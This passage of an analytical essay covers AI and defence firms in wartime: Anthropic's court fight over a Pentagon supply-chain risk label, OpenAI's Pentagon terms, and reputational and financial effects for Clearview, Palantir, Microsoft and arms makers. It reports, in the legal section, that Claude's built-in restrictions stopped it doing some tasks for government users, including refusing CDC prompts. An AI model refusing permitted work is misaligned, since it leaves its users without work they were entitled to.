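|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Free speech | Government retaliated for Anthropic's criticism | Pentagon acted over a contract term |
| Can Claude's maker alter it? | Not once the Pentagon has deployed it | Yes, by training each new version |

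In August, Lin ruled that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version.

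The timing also counted against the Pentagon. Michael wrote his risk memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she struck down the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

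In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under the broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers a supplier that manipulates a product in a way that could deny its use. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into each version of Claude, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

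The majority also found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one 2025 case, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin treated that case as a misunderstanding that Anthropic promptly worked to fix. The case supports both the majority's worry that restrictions can block legitimate work and Lin's finding that nobody had sabotaged anything.

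Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the label. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

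The Pentagon has a serious defence even if it handled the process badly. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army that plans around one model could be in serious trouble if a new version declined part of the work. That is a strong reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to treat the current supplier as a security threat, because the Pentagon tests each version before using it and could keep an old one while it looked for a replacement. The majority answered that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber", which is fair in the long run.

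The two rulings don't formally contradict each other on the designations, because the laws define the risk differently. The free-speech findings are much harder to reconcile, because one court saw the dispute as punishment for criticism and the other saw it as a failed negotiation.

The September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run. The August ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and civilian agencies. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,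 thought it would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models for classified Pentagon work. The company said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Quartz concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought functionally similar terms and that politics probably explained their different treatment.

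OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons terms differed more than they appeared to. OpenAI's published clause barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so the clause may allow uses that Anthropic would have refused. OpenAI also said it would deliver its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve its own cleared staff. In early March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

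In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks these terms would be hard to enforce. She points out that OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to end the contract, and that Anthropic had assumed it was free to do the same. OpenAI's filters and staff give it some practical ability to notice a breach, which Anthropic lacked. But if a company used them to stop a military operation, the Pentagon would have the same reason to blacklist it that the appeals court has now accepted.

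### Leniency, leverage or exposure

Combat use has earned AI companies little leniency from regulators. The EU's military exemption covers every military product, whether or not it has been used in combat, and European privacy regulators kept fining Clearview after Ukraine adopted its software. The clearest relaxations of the rules, such as urgent purchases and the waiver in Directive 3000.09, are meant to get armies what they need quickly, and companies benefit if they have a product ready.

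Combat use can give a firm leverage over its buyers, and Palantir has the most. Once officers organise their work around its Maven software, replacing it means retraining them and rebuilding its links to other systems. A language model inside Maven is easier to replace, but Anthropic had some leverage too. A senior defence official told Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain", and the government kept talking to the company about Mythos, its model with strong cybersecurity skills, after the designations. But being useful did not protect Anthropic, and the same official said the Pentagon would make it "pay a price" for the trouble.

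Anthropic stood to lose much more than its $200 million agreement. The company estimated that if Hegseth's order and the other measures took effect again, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of 2026 revenue overall. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen since March. Lin attributed the rise to her injunction, although demand for Claude from ordinary customers must also have helped. After the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

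The raid and the Iran war made the dispute much worse by giving the Pentagon an incident to cite and the appeals court a reason for caution. They probably did not cause it, since the argument over lawful uses had started months earlier. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

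Influence over the rules is the hardest gain to establish. Shyam Sankar of Palantir and three other current or former technology executives became Army Reserve officers in June 2025 to advise on technology, which gives them unusual access. But Sankar had already been lobbying for faster purchasing for years, and access isn't evidence that he changed a rule. With the "any lawful use" policy, the Pentagon instead rewrote the terms that its suppliers could offer.

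### Proposals for testing and disclosure

The most direct remedy for secret testing by the customer is an independent government office that would test each model in the software soldiers will use, set the pass mark beforehand, and report failures to the legislature. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, but a framework the buyer writes would not make the testers independent.

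Armies will object that such tests take too long when a model changes every few months and the enemy adapts in days. The office could keep a standing set of classified tests and run it on every new version, which would be much quicker than starting over each time. A commander could still get an urgent waiver, but it should expire unless the product passes within a fixed time. The tests would go out of date, as combat data do, so officers might trust a passing score too much.

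A second proposal is to require armies to record which AI system contributed to a strike, and to tell legislators in confidence when an investigation finds that the system's output played a part in civilian deaths. Such a rule would have made it possible to answer the question about the Iranian school. Militaries may worry that leaks would show an enemy how they choose targets, and companies may worry that their software would be blamed for an officer's mistake. Both risks are real, but closed committees already handle comparable secrets, and a log that included the officer's decisions would help a company whose model had been right.

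Duffy wants Congress to set the limits on military AI and surveillance because a company's terms of service can't. A statute would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid a limit by switching to a more compliant company. Opponents can reply that legislators move slowly and that a ban written for today's unreliable models might prevent the use of better ones. Congress could partly meet that objection by making limits expire unless renewed.

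She also wants lawmakers to clarify that supply-chain laws meant for foreign adversaries can't be used to retaliate against American companies. A complete exemption would be unwise, because an American company could have a compromised employee or a dangerous fault. A narrower change would bar whoever is negotiating with a company from judging the risk it poses. The Pentagon's regulations for Section 3252 call for an assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was bargaining with Anthropic. The designation that the appeals court upheld also relied largely on his memo.

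## How combat use changes a firm's reputation

In the days after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic, Claude passed ChatGPT in US app downloads. The refusal that lost the company its place in military systems also attracted customers who wanted a chatbot for work or homework.

A firm's reputation is what people expect of it, and different groups expect different things, so one deployment can please some and put off others. Army buyers want a supplier that will still provide support during an attack. Investors look for orders. Engineers ask what their work will be used for, and hospitals ask whether they can trust the company with patients' records. Most of the public hears little more than which side the company was on.

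Critics often accuse companies of using a war to launder their reputations, meaning that a good cause makes people forget what they held against the company. Others expect a war to damage a company's reputation among people who previously had no complaint against it. Testing either claim means comparing an audience's opinion before and after the deployment and accounting for everything else the company did in the meantime, which in Palantir's case was a great deal.

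### Clearview's free licences for Ukraine

Clearview copied people's photographs from the web without asking them. Cost reports in *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software* that before Russia's full-scale invasion, Australia had found that this broke its privacy law, and Canada's privacy commissioner had declared the service illegal and told the company to remove Canadians' faces. Investors were less concerned and put $30 million into the company in 2021.

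*Clearview AI used in Ukraine to identify deceased soldiers* (Hill, 2022) describes a letter that chief executive Hoan Ton-That wrote in the weeks after the invasion, offering Ukraine the software for free. Critics questioned his motives almost at once. Privacy International complained in *The Clearview/Ukraine partnership* (2022) that "no human tragedy is off-limits" to surveillance companies that want to clean up their image. An industry analyst said in InformationWeek's *Clearview AI Offers Face Recognition AI to Ukraine* that the offer might be an attempt at rehabilitation, and an opinion column in Asharq Al-Awsat said it felt like a publicity stunt. The column also printed the company's denial, that Ton-That "saw the suffering in Ukraine" and wanted to help. He may well have wanted both to help and to improve the company's image. Much of the coverage repeated the old charges against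 the company alongside news of the offer, which kept those charges in public view.

European privacy regulators kept fining Clearview after its offer to Ukraine, even though their governments were arming the country. Italy had fined the company €20 million a few days before the offer became public. Britain followed with £7.5 million in May 2022, Greece and France with €20 million each later that year, and the Netherlands with €30.5 million in 2024.

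Collecting the money has been much harder. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, treats the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing its privacy law and thinks the test is going badly. Clearview was still fighting the British fine in the Court of Appeal in October 2026. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, it argued that its software does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business. Clearview also cited its work for foreign police in its defence. Privacy International replied that having such customers does not exempt the company from British data law, Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. In the United States, an appeals court threw out the company's settlement with people whose photographs it had used, partly because the benefits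 for many of them were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

Police and government agencies have kept buying Clearview AI's facial recognition software. 商傳媒's *Clearview AI人臉辨識擴及美哥執法機關 哥國四年砸174萬美元引發隱私疑慮* (2026), which summarises reporting by the trade site Biometric Update, lists several cases. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency paid $63,000 for a subscription in March 2026. The police in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, renewed for three years at a total of $67,500. The sheriff of Harris County, Texas, withdrew a $288,000 proposal that wasn't ready. Colombia's national police spent about $1.74 million over four years. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs was already running the software when it sought six accounts for missing-person cases, according to Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*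 (2026).

One of the Colombian contracts forbids the supplier from mentioning the police in any publicity. The clause may be routine, since police forces often restrict what their suppliers say publicly, but it would be surprising from a buyer proud to be associated with Clearview.

These sales are fairly small, and American police were buying the software before the war, so it is hard to credit Ukraine with much of the business. At most, the war gave Clearview a respectable story to tell buyers who were already willing. Privacy regulators were concerned with whether the company had a right to the photographs, and the software's use in Ukraine had no bearing on that.

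### Palantir and its civilian customers

Alex Karp went to Kyiv in 2022 partly to improve Palantir's image, and investors have since become more confident in the company. In August 2026 it reported 93 percent revenue growth, and its shares rose sharply. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (Fore, 2026) quotes Karp in its headline as saying, "For the first time people believe us." Most of the revenue growth had little to do with Ukraine, though the war may have helped.

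Armies are more divided over Palantir. The US military made the company's Maven system a long-term programme, and Britain's defence ministry has a £240 million deal with the company. Germany's armed forces do not plan to give it any contracts for now. Thomas Daum, who runs their cyber defence, said they were interested in what the software could do for their database, but that letting industry staff into it was "simply inconceivable at the moment", according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026). He didn't doubt the product, and a combat record does not address his objection to who would see the data.

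Germany's domestic intelligence agency has reportedly chosen ChapsVision, a French rival to Palantir, although neither the agency nor ChapsVision has confirmed it. DW's *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software* (2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told the newspaper Bild that the German debate about such software sounded like talk of witchcraft.

The German public is wary too. In Verian's *Einstellungen zum geplanten Einsatz von Palantir-Software II* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,009 voters, 68 percent thought it wrong to use Palantir's software across the country's police and 27 percent thought it right. Even among voters for the governing Christian Democrats, 54 percent were opposed and 41 percent in favor. But a campaign group paid for the poll, and the question mentioned critics' worries about the company's closeness to President Trump and about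 German data leaking to the United States. Only 16 percent of respondents considered America under Trump a trustworthy security partner. The poll therefore measures distrust of Washington at least as much as distrust of Palantir. Its question about the software also does not mention war.

Britain is a better test, because Palantir won its largest civilian contract there after it had started work in Ukraine. In November 2023, seventeen months after Karp's trip, the National Health Service in England chose a consortium led by Palantir to link data across hospitals, for up to £330 million. So Palantir's work in the war did not deter the health service at the time. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the contract runs for three committed years from March 2024, with options to extend it by two years and then by one year twice, to March 2031 at the latest.

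The public argument over Palantir intensified in 2026. Understanding Patient Data, a British group that studies attitudes to health records, counted 40 articles about Palantir and the health platform in 2025 and 203 in the first half of 2026. In April, MPs called the contract "shameful", and the doctors' union and others raised concerns about the company's military and surveillance work as well as patient trust and data security, according to The BMJ's *Palantir*. In May, London's mayor blocked a £50 million deal between Palantir and the city's police, according to Alliance News' *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026). More than 300,000 people signed petitions against the company's public contracts, according to The Week's *Is Palantir fit for UK consumption?*.

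In November the government extended the NHS contract to March 2029 and ruled out any further extension. Good Law Project, which had campaigned against the deal, celebrated the result in *WIN* (2026). *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Palantir spokesperson calling the same decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Both had a point, since Palantir gained the two-year extension that campaigners wanted to stop but lost the chance of the last two years.

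Ministers kept Palantir's NHS software because removing it would have been "too disruptive", but they will replace it because James Frith, the minister in charge, wants to avoid "over-dependence". *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* (Marsden, 2026) reports that officials had also warned Palantir's political reputation would make hospitals slower to adopt the software. Slower adoption is a commercial cost because a platform for linking hospitals is worth less with every hospital that stays out.

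Patients can also refuse to let the NHS share their records for research and planning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* that Frith told MPs mistrust of Palantir was driving these opt-outs, which had risen by roughly 60,000 in four months. About 3.6 million of England's roughly 64 million registered patients (5.6 percent) had opted out by the end of May, so an extra 60,000 would raise the total by less than 2 percent.

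Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* offers some support for the minister's explanation. Of 1,279 adults surveyed in May 2026, a third remembered news stories about Palantir. Among those, 41 percent said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay out, and 29 percent said the stories did not. The stories made almost no difference to whether people supported the use of patient data in general. However, people's accounts of whether they have opted out are unreliable, since 27 percent of the sample believed they had, nearly five times the official rate.

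Campaigners against Palantir's role in British public services cite its connection to war. Medact's *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026), written by health workers for hospital managers, opens with chief executive Alex Karp saying that Palantir exists to "scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them". The 38 Degrees petition *Stop Palantir taking over our public services!* lists the company's links to the Israeli military among its reasons, along with its links to the US immigration agency ICE and a co-founder's donations to Trump. But when the Commons science committee urged ministers in June to cancel Palantir's NHS contract, it based its case on dependence on a few big American companies, according to Healthcare Management's *MPs urge Government to cancel Palantir's NHS contract*.

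British newspapers took much more interest in Palantir in 2026 than in 2023, although the company had been supplying ICE since 2011 and Ukraine since 2022. A change that late is more likely to come from the politics of Trump's second term than from the war in Ukraine. In 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million no-bid contract for a system that tracks deportations, and in April 2026 Karp and a co-author published a short manifesto that described some cultures as "regressive and harmful" (Fortune, 2026). Gaza probably contributed too, but petitions list it with other complaints, so they don't show how much.

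### Microsoft in two wars

Microsoft's case is easier to interpret because the company supplied much the same product, cloud computing, to armies in two wars. By the end of 2022 it had given Ukraine technology worth more than $400 million, including help moving government data out of reach of Russian missiles. The company advertised this work, and no notable staff protest followed.

Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military drew a very different reaction during the war in Gaza. Employees had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024. In April 2025 two of them interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary event and lost their jobs. The next month Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza.

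On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Sources in the unit said the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes. Microsoft ordered an outside review. Later that month protesters, some of them Microsoft staff, occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft dismissed several employees involved in the protests.

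On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the review found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft's privacy commitments stop it from reading customers' files, so the reviewers worked from its own business records. That helps to explain how the company could deny the harm in May and act in September. It also makes the May statement look much weaker, because Microsoft couldn't vouch for what it couldn't see the army storing.

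The restriction was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military, so the protesters did not get what they had asked for. It is also uncertain how much they achieved, since Microsoft had changed little in more than a year of protest before a detailed press report led it to act in seven weeks. But the protesters kept people inside the company discussing the subject, and a press report is more dangerous to an employer whose staff are already angry.

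The product was nearly the same in both wars, so the difference in reaction must come mostly from the wars themselves. Microsoft's staff could see the Ukrainian government's data as something to protect from an invader, whereas in Gaza the customer was recording the calls of people who had no say in it.

### Downloads after Anthropic's refusal

The surge in downloads came within days of the news that Anthropic would not drop its two limits. The new customers were responding to that refusal, since Claude's part in the raid on Venezuela had been in the news for weeks without a comparable surge. The US military was also reportedly using Claude in its strikes on Iran at the time, so the new customers either didn't know this or judged Anthropic by its refusal.

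The download figures don't show how long the effect lasted. Download charts count new installations over a short period, so an app can reach the top after a week of attention and then fall without losing any users. The share of March's new users who were still opening Claude in the summer would answer the question, but companies rarely publish such figures. Later growth wouldn't prove much either, because Anthropic kept releasing better models, which could also have attracted users.

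The Axios Harris poll, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's hundred most visible companies, is weak evidence that refusing the Pentagon's terms gave Anthropic a lasting gain. The ranking published in May 2026 put Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, but the survey ran from 13 February to 3 March (Axios 2026). Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February, so most of the answers probably came in before the refusal. Anthropic already had a good reputation, at least among people who had heard of it.

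In the poll, Anthropic's score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's gap had widened from one point in 2024 to twelve, with Republicans rating it higher. A company that fights a Republican administration might expect to lose support among Republicans. That may have happened to Anthropic after 3 March, but only the next ranking could show it.

### Staff and recruits

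In one respect, employees have more power over an AI company than customers do, because a few hundred researchers would be very hard to replace. Google's staff used that power against Project Maven in 2018, but AI companies have been less accommodating since 2025. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, were trying to join a union, partly because of that change and the company's Israeli contracts.

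During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in support of Anthropic's two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI, facing objections from its own staff as well as from outside, tightened the agreement's surveillance terms that month but kept the contract.

Palantir's staff have been uneasy too. Some were "starting to wonder if they're the bad guys", as The Week quotes from Wired, and in April 2026 Fortune's *Palantir Technologies* reported that employees were questioning the company's commitment to civil liberties. These worries came up around Karp's manifesto. People who join Palantir know that it works for armies, and those who object mostly don't apply. The same selection should protect drone makers such as Anduril from staff unease, because their engineers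 knew from the start that they would be working on weapons. Microsoft and Google hired most of their people to build office software and search, so a military contract can feel to those employees like a change in the terms of the job.

The effect on recruitment is harder to see, because nobody counts the people who decide not to apply. A poll gives a rough idea of how many Americans would object in principle. In YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026), 52 percent of 1,120 adults agreed with a statement from Palantir's manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to take part in the nation's defence, and 20 percent disagreed. Agreement was 70 percent among people over 65 but only 39 percent among those aged 30 to 44, who include many of the industry's experienced engineers. But most of the others in that group were unsure, and 24 percent disagreed, so a company that does defence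 work still has plenty of people to hire.

### When a war launders a reputation, and when it stains one

The evidence that combat use launders a firm's reputation is strongest for armies, investors and people in Ukraine. These audiences had few moral objections to begin with, so they gained confidence that the company would deliver. "Laundering" overstates this ordinary improvement in reputation. There is almost no evidence that combat use improved a firm's reputation with people who did object, such as privacy regulators.

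The evidence that combat use damages a firm's reputation is strongest among staff and civilian customers, and over Gaza. Microsoft is the clearest example, because a specific use of its product led the company to pull back in a specific way. The evidence from Palantir is weaker than its critics suppose, since its work for ICE and its founders' politics would have made it enemies in Britain and Germany without any war. Work in Ukraine seems to have hurt hardly any firm's reputation in the West. Russians presumably see that work differently, including the soldiers' families whom Ukrainian officials found with the help of Clearview's software.

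The use of AI in Venezuela and Iran is too recent to judge its effect on firms' reputations with much confidence. The one clear change came when a company set limits on the American government's use of its AI, which hurt its reputation with the Pentagon and improved it with people choosing a chatbot. A company that had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms might not have lost any standing with consumers, because they would never have heard about the agreement.

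A survey experiment could fairly cheaply separate the effect of war work on a company's reputation from the effect of the rest of its record. Pollsters would randomly divide respondents into four groups and give them all the same short description of Palantir. One group would also read a sentence about Ukraine, another a sentence about Gaza and a third a sentence about ICE, while the fourth would read only the description. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap of about four or five percentage points between groups in the share who trust the company with health records would be unlikely to arise by chance.

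## Whether firms have reason to seek out wars and other crises

People who accuse AI and defence firms of exploiting war often conflate three claims: that firms enter wars already under way, that they gain if a war lasts, and that they act to start wars or keep them going. Evidence for the first is easy to find, and critics sometimes treat it as proof of the third. But a firm can enter a war, and earn more the longer it lasts, without doing anything to start or prolong it.

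Firms do enter wars already under way. Karp drove to Kyiv just over three months after the invasion, and hundreds of foreign companies have applied to "Test in Ukraine". Wars also attract share sales. In April 2026 AEVEX, an American maker of loitering munitions, offered shares to the public after a year in which it took in $432.9 million and lost $16.8 million, according to Washington Technology's *AEVEX sets the size, specs of its public offering* (2026). The Financial Express reported that a growing number of defence-linked companies wanted to list while the Iran war gave them an opening. The war probably affected the timing of listings more than the decision to list, because a listing takes months to prepare. Two other defence and space companies, Voyager and Firefly, went public in 2025, before the Iran war began.

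### A rule for deciding whether to go

A firm that is thinking of sending a product to a war can set the likely gain against the cost. It should deploy if

pG − (1 − p)qL + D > C

where p is the chance that the product succeeds, G the gain from a publicised success, q the chance that a failure becomes public, L the loss if it does, D the value of what the engineers learn either way, and C the cost of going.

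Suppose a product has a 30 percent chance of success, G and L are both $100 million, D is $5 million and C is $20 million. If one failure in ten becomes public, the left side is 30 − 7 + 5, or $28 million, which exceeds the $20 million cost, so the firm goes. If every failure becomes public, the left side is 30 − 70 + 5, or −$35 million, and the firm stays away. The product is equally unreliable in both cases, and the decision changes when about 21 percent of failures become public.

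Secrecy also gives firms reason to bring products that are less likely to work. A firm with these costs needs a 57.5 percent chance of success to make the trip worthwhile if every failure becomes public, but only 23 percent if one in ten does.

Other firms face different numbers. The table keeps G at $100 million and gives every amount in millions of dollars.

| Firm | p | q | L | D | C | Left side | Decision |
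|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures become public | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 28 | Goes |
| Every failure becomes public | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | −35 | Stays away |
| Start-up with little to lose | 0.3 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 21 | Goes |
| Supplier of free software | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 6 | Goes |
| Engineers learn a great deal | 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 70 | 20 | 30 | Goes |

A start-up worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million, so it may go to a war zone even if everyone would hear about a failure. A company giving away software it has already written spends very little, so it can afford to try a product that will probably fail.

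The numbers are invented, and the rule counts the people a failed weapon hurts only if their injuries make the news and add to L. The rule also assumes that the firm can publicise its successes. Firms usually can, at least through totals and selected videos, while the host's secrecy laws keep many failures from becoming public.

### Anduril's engineers and the free offers

Anduril says it has kept a nearly continuous presence in Ukraine at its own expense. According to Chomsky, the money came from its research funds, and its engineers worked beside Ukrainian units, collecting data and installing updates. A company that pays for such work itself must expect to learn a lot. Anduril also had some income from the war, since it sent Altius drones in 2023 under a $40 million contract. What it learned was useful elsewhere. By its own count, 13 US Army units flew the Ghost X, which it had redesigned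 using Ukrainian feedback, for more than 1,200 hours in a year.

Anduril's failures stayed out of the news for a long time. Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024, but most people learned of this only when the Wall Street Journal reported it in November 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Investors had valued the company at $30.5 billion that June, though they may have known more than the public did. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* lists other troubles that surfaced the same week as the Journal's report, including an incident in May in which more than a dozen drone boats stopped working. Anduril published its own account of its failures after Reuters asked for comment, according to DroneXL (2025). Its spokeswoman said that the Altius had logged over 2,000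 hours in tests and deployments, but didn't give a success rate.

The publicity did little visible harm to Anduril, which investors valued at $61 billion by July 2026. Because the rule multiplies q by L, a firm will make the same choice whether it expects its failures to stay secret or expects buyers to forgive them, and Anduril could have expected either.

Anyone can make the rule fit a decision by choosing the numbers afterwards. A fairer test would be to change q and see who drops out. If Brave1 announced that it would publish every report from "Test in Ukraine", the rule predicts that established companies with doubtful products would withdraw, while start-ups with little to lose would keep applying.

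The free offers also fit the rule. Palantir charged Ukraine nothing and got allied governments to cover part of its costs, which reduced C. Clearview made its free offer when privacy regulators were already fining it, so one more embarrassment would have done it little further harm. Both offers made sense even if neither company wanted the war. The rule explains why a company would go once a war has begun, but how long it would like the war to last depends on a different calculation.

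### Who gains if a war lasts

Whether a company has reason to seek out wars and other crises depends mostly on what it sells. Every strike drone launched needs a replacement, so the maker of the Hornet, of which Ukraine fired more than 10,000 in three months, sells more the longer the fighting lasts. A software company that charges by the year also keeps earning, but one that gave its product away to build a reputation may already have most of the reputation it wanted, since further combat use adds very little.

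Investors often behave as if peace were bad for arms makers. Zakomoldina, in *Ukraine peace talks drive down European defense stocks*, reports that European defence shares, led by Saab, Rheinmetall and Renk, fell sharply on 16 December 2025 on news of negotiations. They fell again in September 2026 when Russia and the United States seemed to be moving closer, though Völkl (2026), in *Rheinmetall, Renk und Hensoldt*, thought demand for weapons was still strong. The event study *The effects of the Russia–Ukraine war and the Wagner Group coup* found that European defence shares also had negative abnormal returns on the first trading day after the Wagner mercenaries rebelled against Moscow in June 2023. Investors may have thought the rebellion could end the war early, but one day's trading is thin evidence of their reasons.

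War by itself does not keep defence shares high. By mid-June 2026 an index of European defence shares had lost more than 15 percent since January, despite wars in Ukraine and Iran that year. BFM.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, gives strained public finances and expensive energy among the reasons. A war in the Gulf can raise energy prices, which leaves European governments with less to spend on weapons. In November, while Ukraine was still at war, the Czech arms group CSG cut its profit-margin targets and its shares fell by more than 20 percent, pulling Rheinmetall's down too, according to *CSG crasht, Rheinmetall fällt* (2026).

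SAFE Finance Blog's *What two conflicts reveal about investor expectations in the global arms industry* (2026) compares the invasion of Ukraine with the Hamas attack of October 2023 and argues that share prices respond more to changes in government policy than to fighting. European governments rearmed after the invasion, but the attack prompted no such change. Israel accounts for only about 1 percent of the world's military spending, so even a full mobilisation there would do little for the global industry. Some companies, including Boeing, had negative returns during the invasion of Ukraine.

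*Weapons and wealth* (Comincioli, Donadelli and Rizzati, 2025) examines share prices around the EU's Readiness 2030 rearmament plan, which was announced without a new war. Defence shares had strong abnormal gains, mostly before the announcement, presumably because investors expected it. High-tech companies had weak or negative returns, which suggests that investors don't automatically expect technology companies to share in the orders when governments promise to rearm.

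The industry tells shareholders that its business does not depend on continued fighting. CSG (2026) expected a ceasefire to shift orders between Ukraine and NATO countries as armies refilled their stockpiles, and said the threat behind European rearmament "will persist regardless of any ceasefire". CSG had recently listed its shares and had a strong reason to reassure shareholders. But *Markets cashed in on the war in Ukraine* (Edwards, 2025) reports that analysts at the bank Macquarie reached the same conclusion, because NATO countries had committed to spending 5 percent of GDP on defence and would continue to distrust Russia. If they are right, large European arms makers depend more on governments continuing to feel threatened than on the fighting itself.

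Some Ukrainian manufacturers might do better in peacetime. The army now has first claim on what they make, and the investor Roman Sulzhyk expected the sector to be worth several times more if it could export on a large scale after the war. That is one investor's guess, and a company that sells only to the defence ministry could easily fail before foreign orders arrive.

### Erik Prince's letter and the filings

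In June 2026 Erik Prince, the chairman of the drone-software company Swarmer, wrote to shareholders that demand in Ukraine may change when the fighting ends. That comes close to saying publicly that peace could cost the company money. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munition, gives a similar warning in its annual report for the year to April 2026. It names the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran and says its results could suffer if "overseas operations slow down or cease in key operational areas".

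Such statements show that peace could hurt a company's business, but not whether the company would try to prevent it. Companies can be sued under American securities law for hiding known risks, so their lawyers list risks of all kinds. AeroVironment's list also includes delayed budgets, currency movements and the difficulty of obtaining export permits.

The companies' later actions are better evidence. Swarmer had 62 employees when it listed in March. In August Swarmer (2026) announced that it was forming an air-defence company, Vectus Air Defense Systems, with Prince. In September it agreed to buy the ground-robot maker Ratel, which would bring the combined workforce to about 500, and in November it said the purchase would let it sell complete systems instead of only software. These steps suggest that Swarmer is looking for customers in more than one war.

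The Ratel purchase would make Swarmer more dependent on Ukraine, at least at first, because most of Ratel's orders come from there. According to secwatch.observer, Ratel's owners would receive about 1.1 million shares at closing and up to 4.4 million more if the company meets its targets for 2026 to 2028. Half the cash also depends on those targets. If they are sales targets, an early end to the war could cost the owners most of their payment, unless exports replaced the lost Ukrainian orders.

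Prince also looks for business in other crises. In 2025 another of his companies, Vectus Global, made a ten-year deal with Haiti's government to fight the gangs that control much of the capital. The gangs were there long before his company, so here too it entered a conflict already under way.

### Starting or prolonging a war

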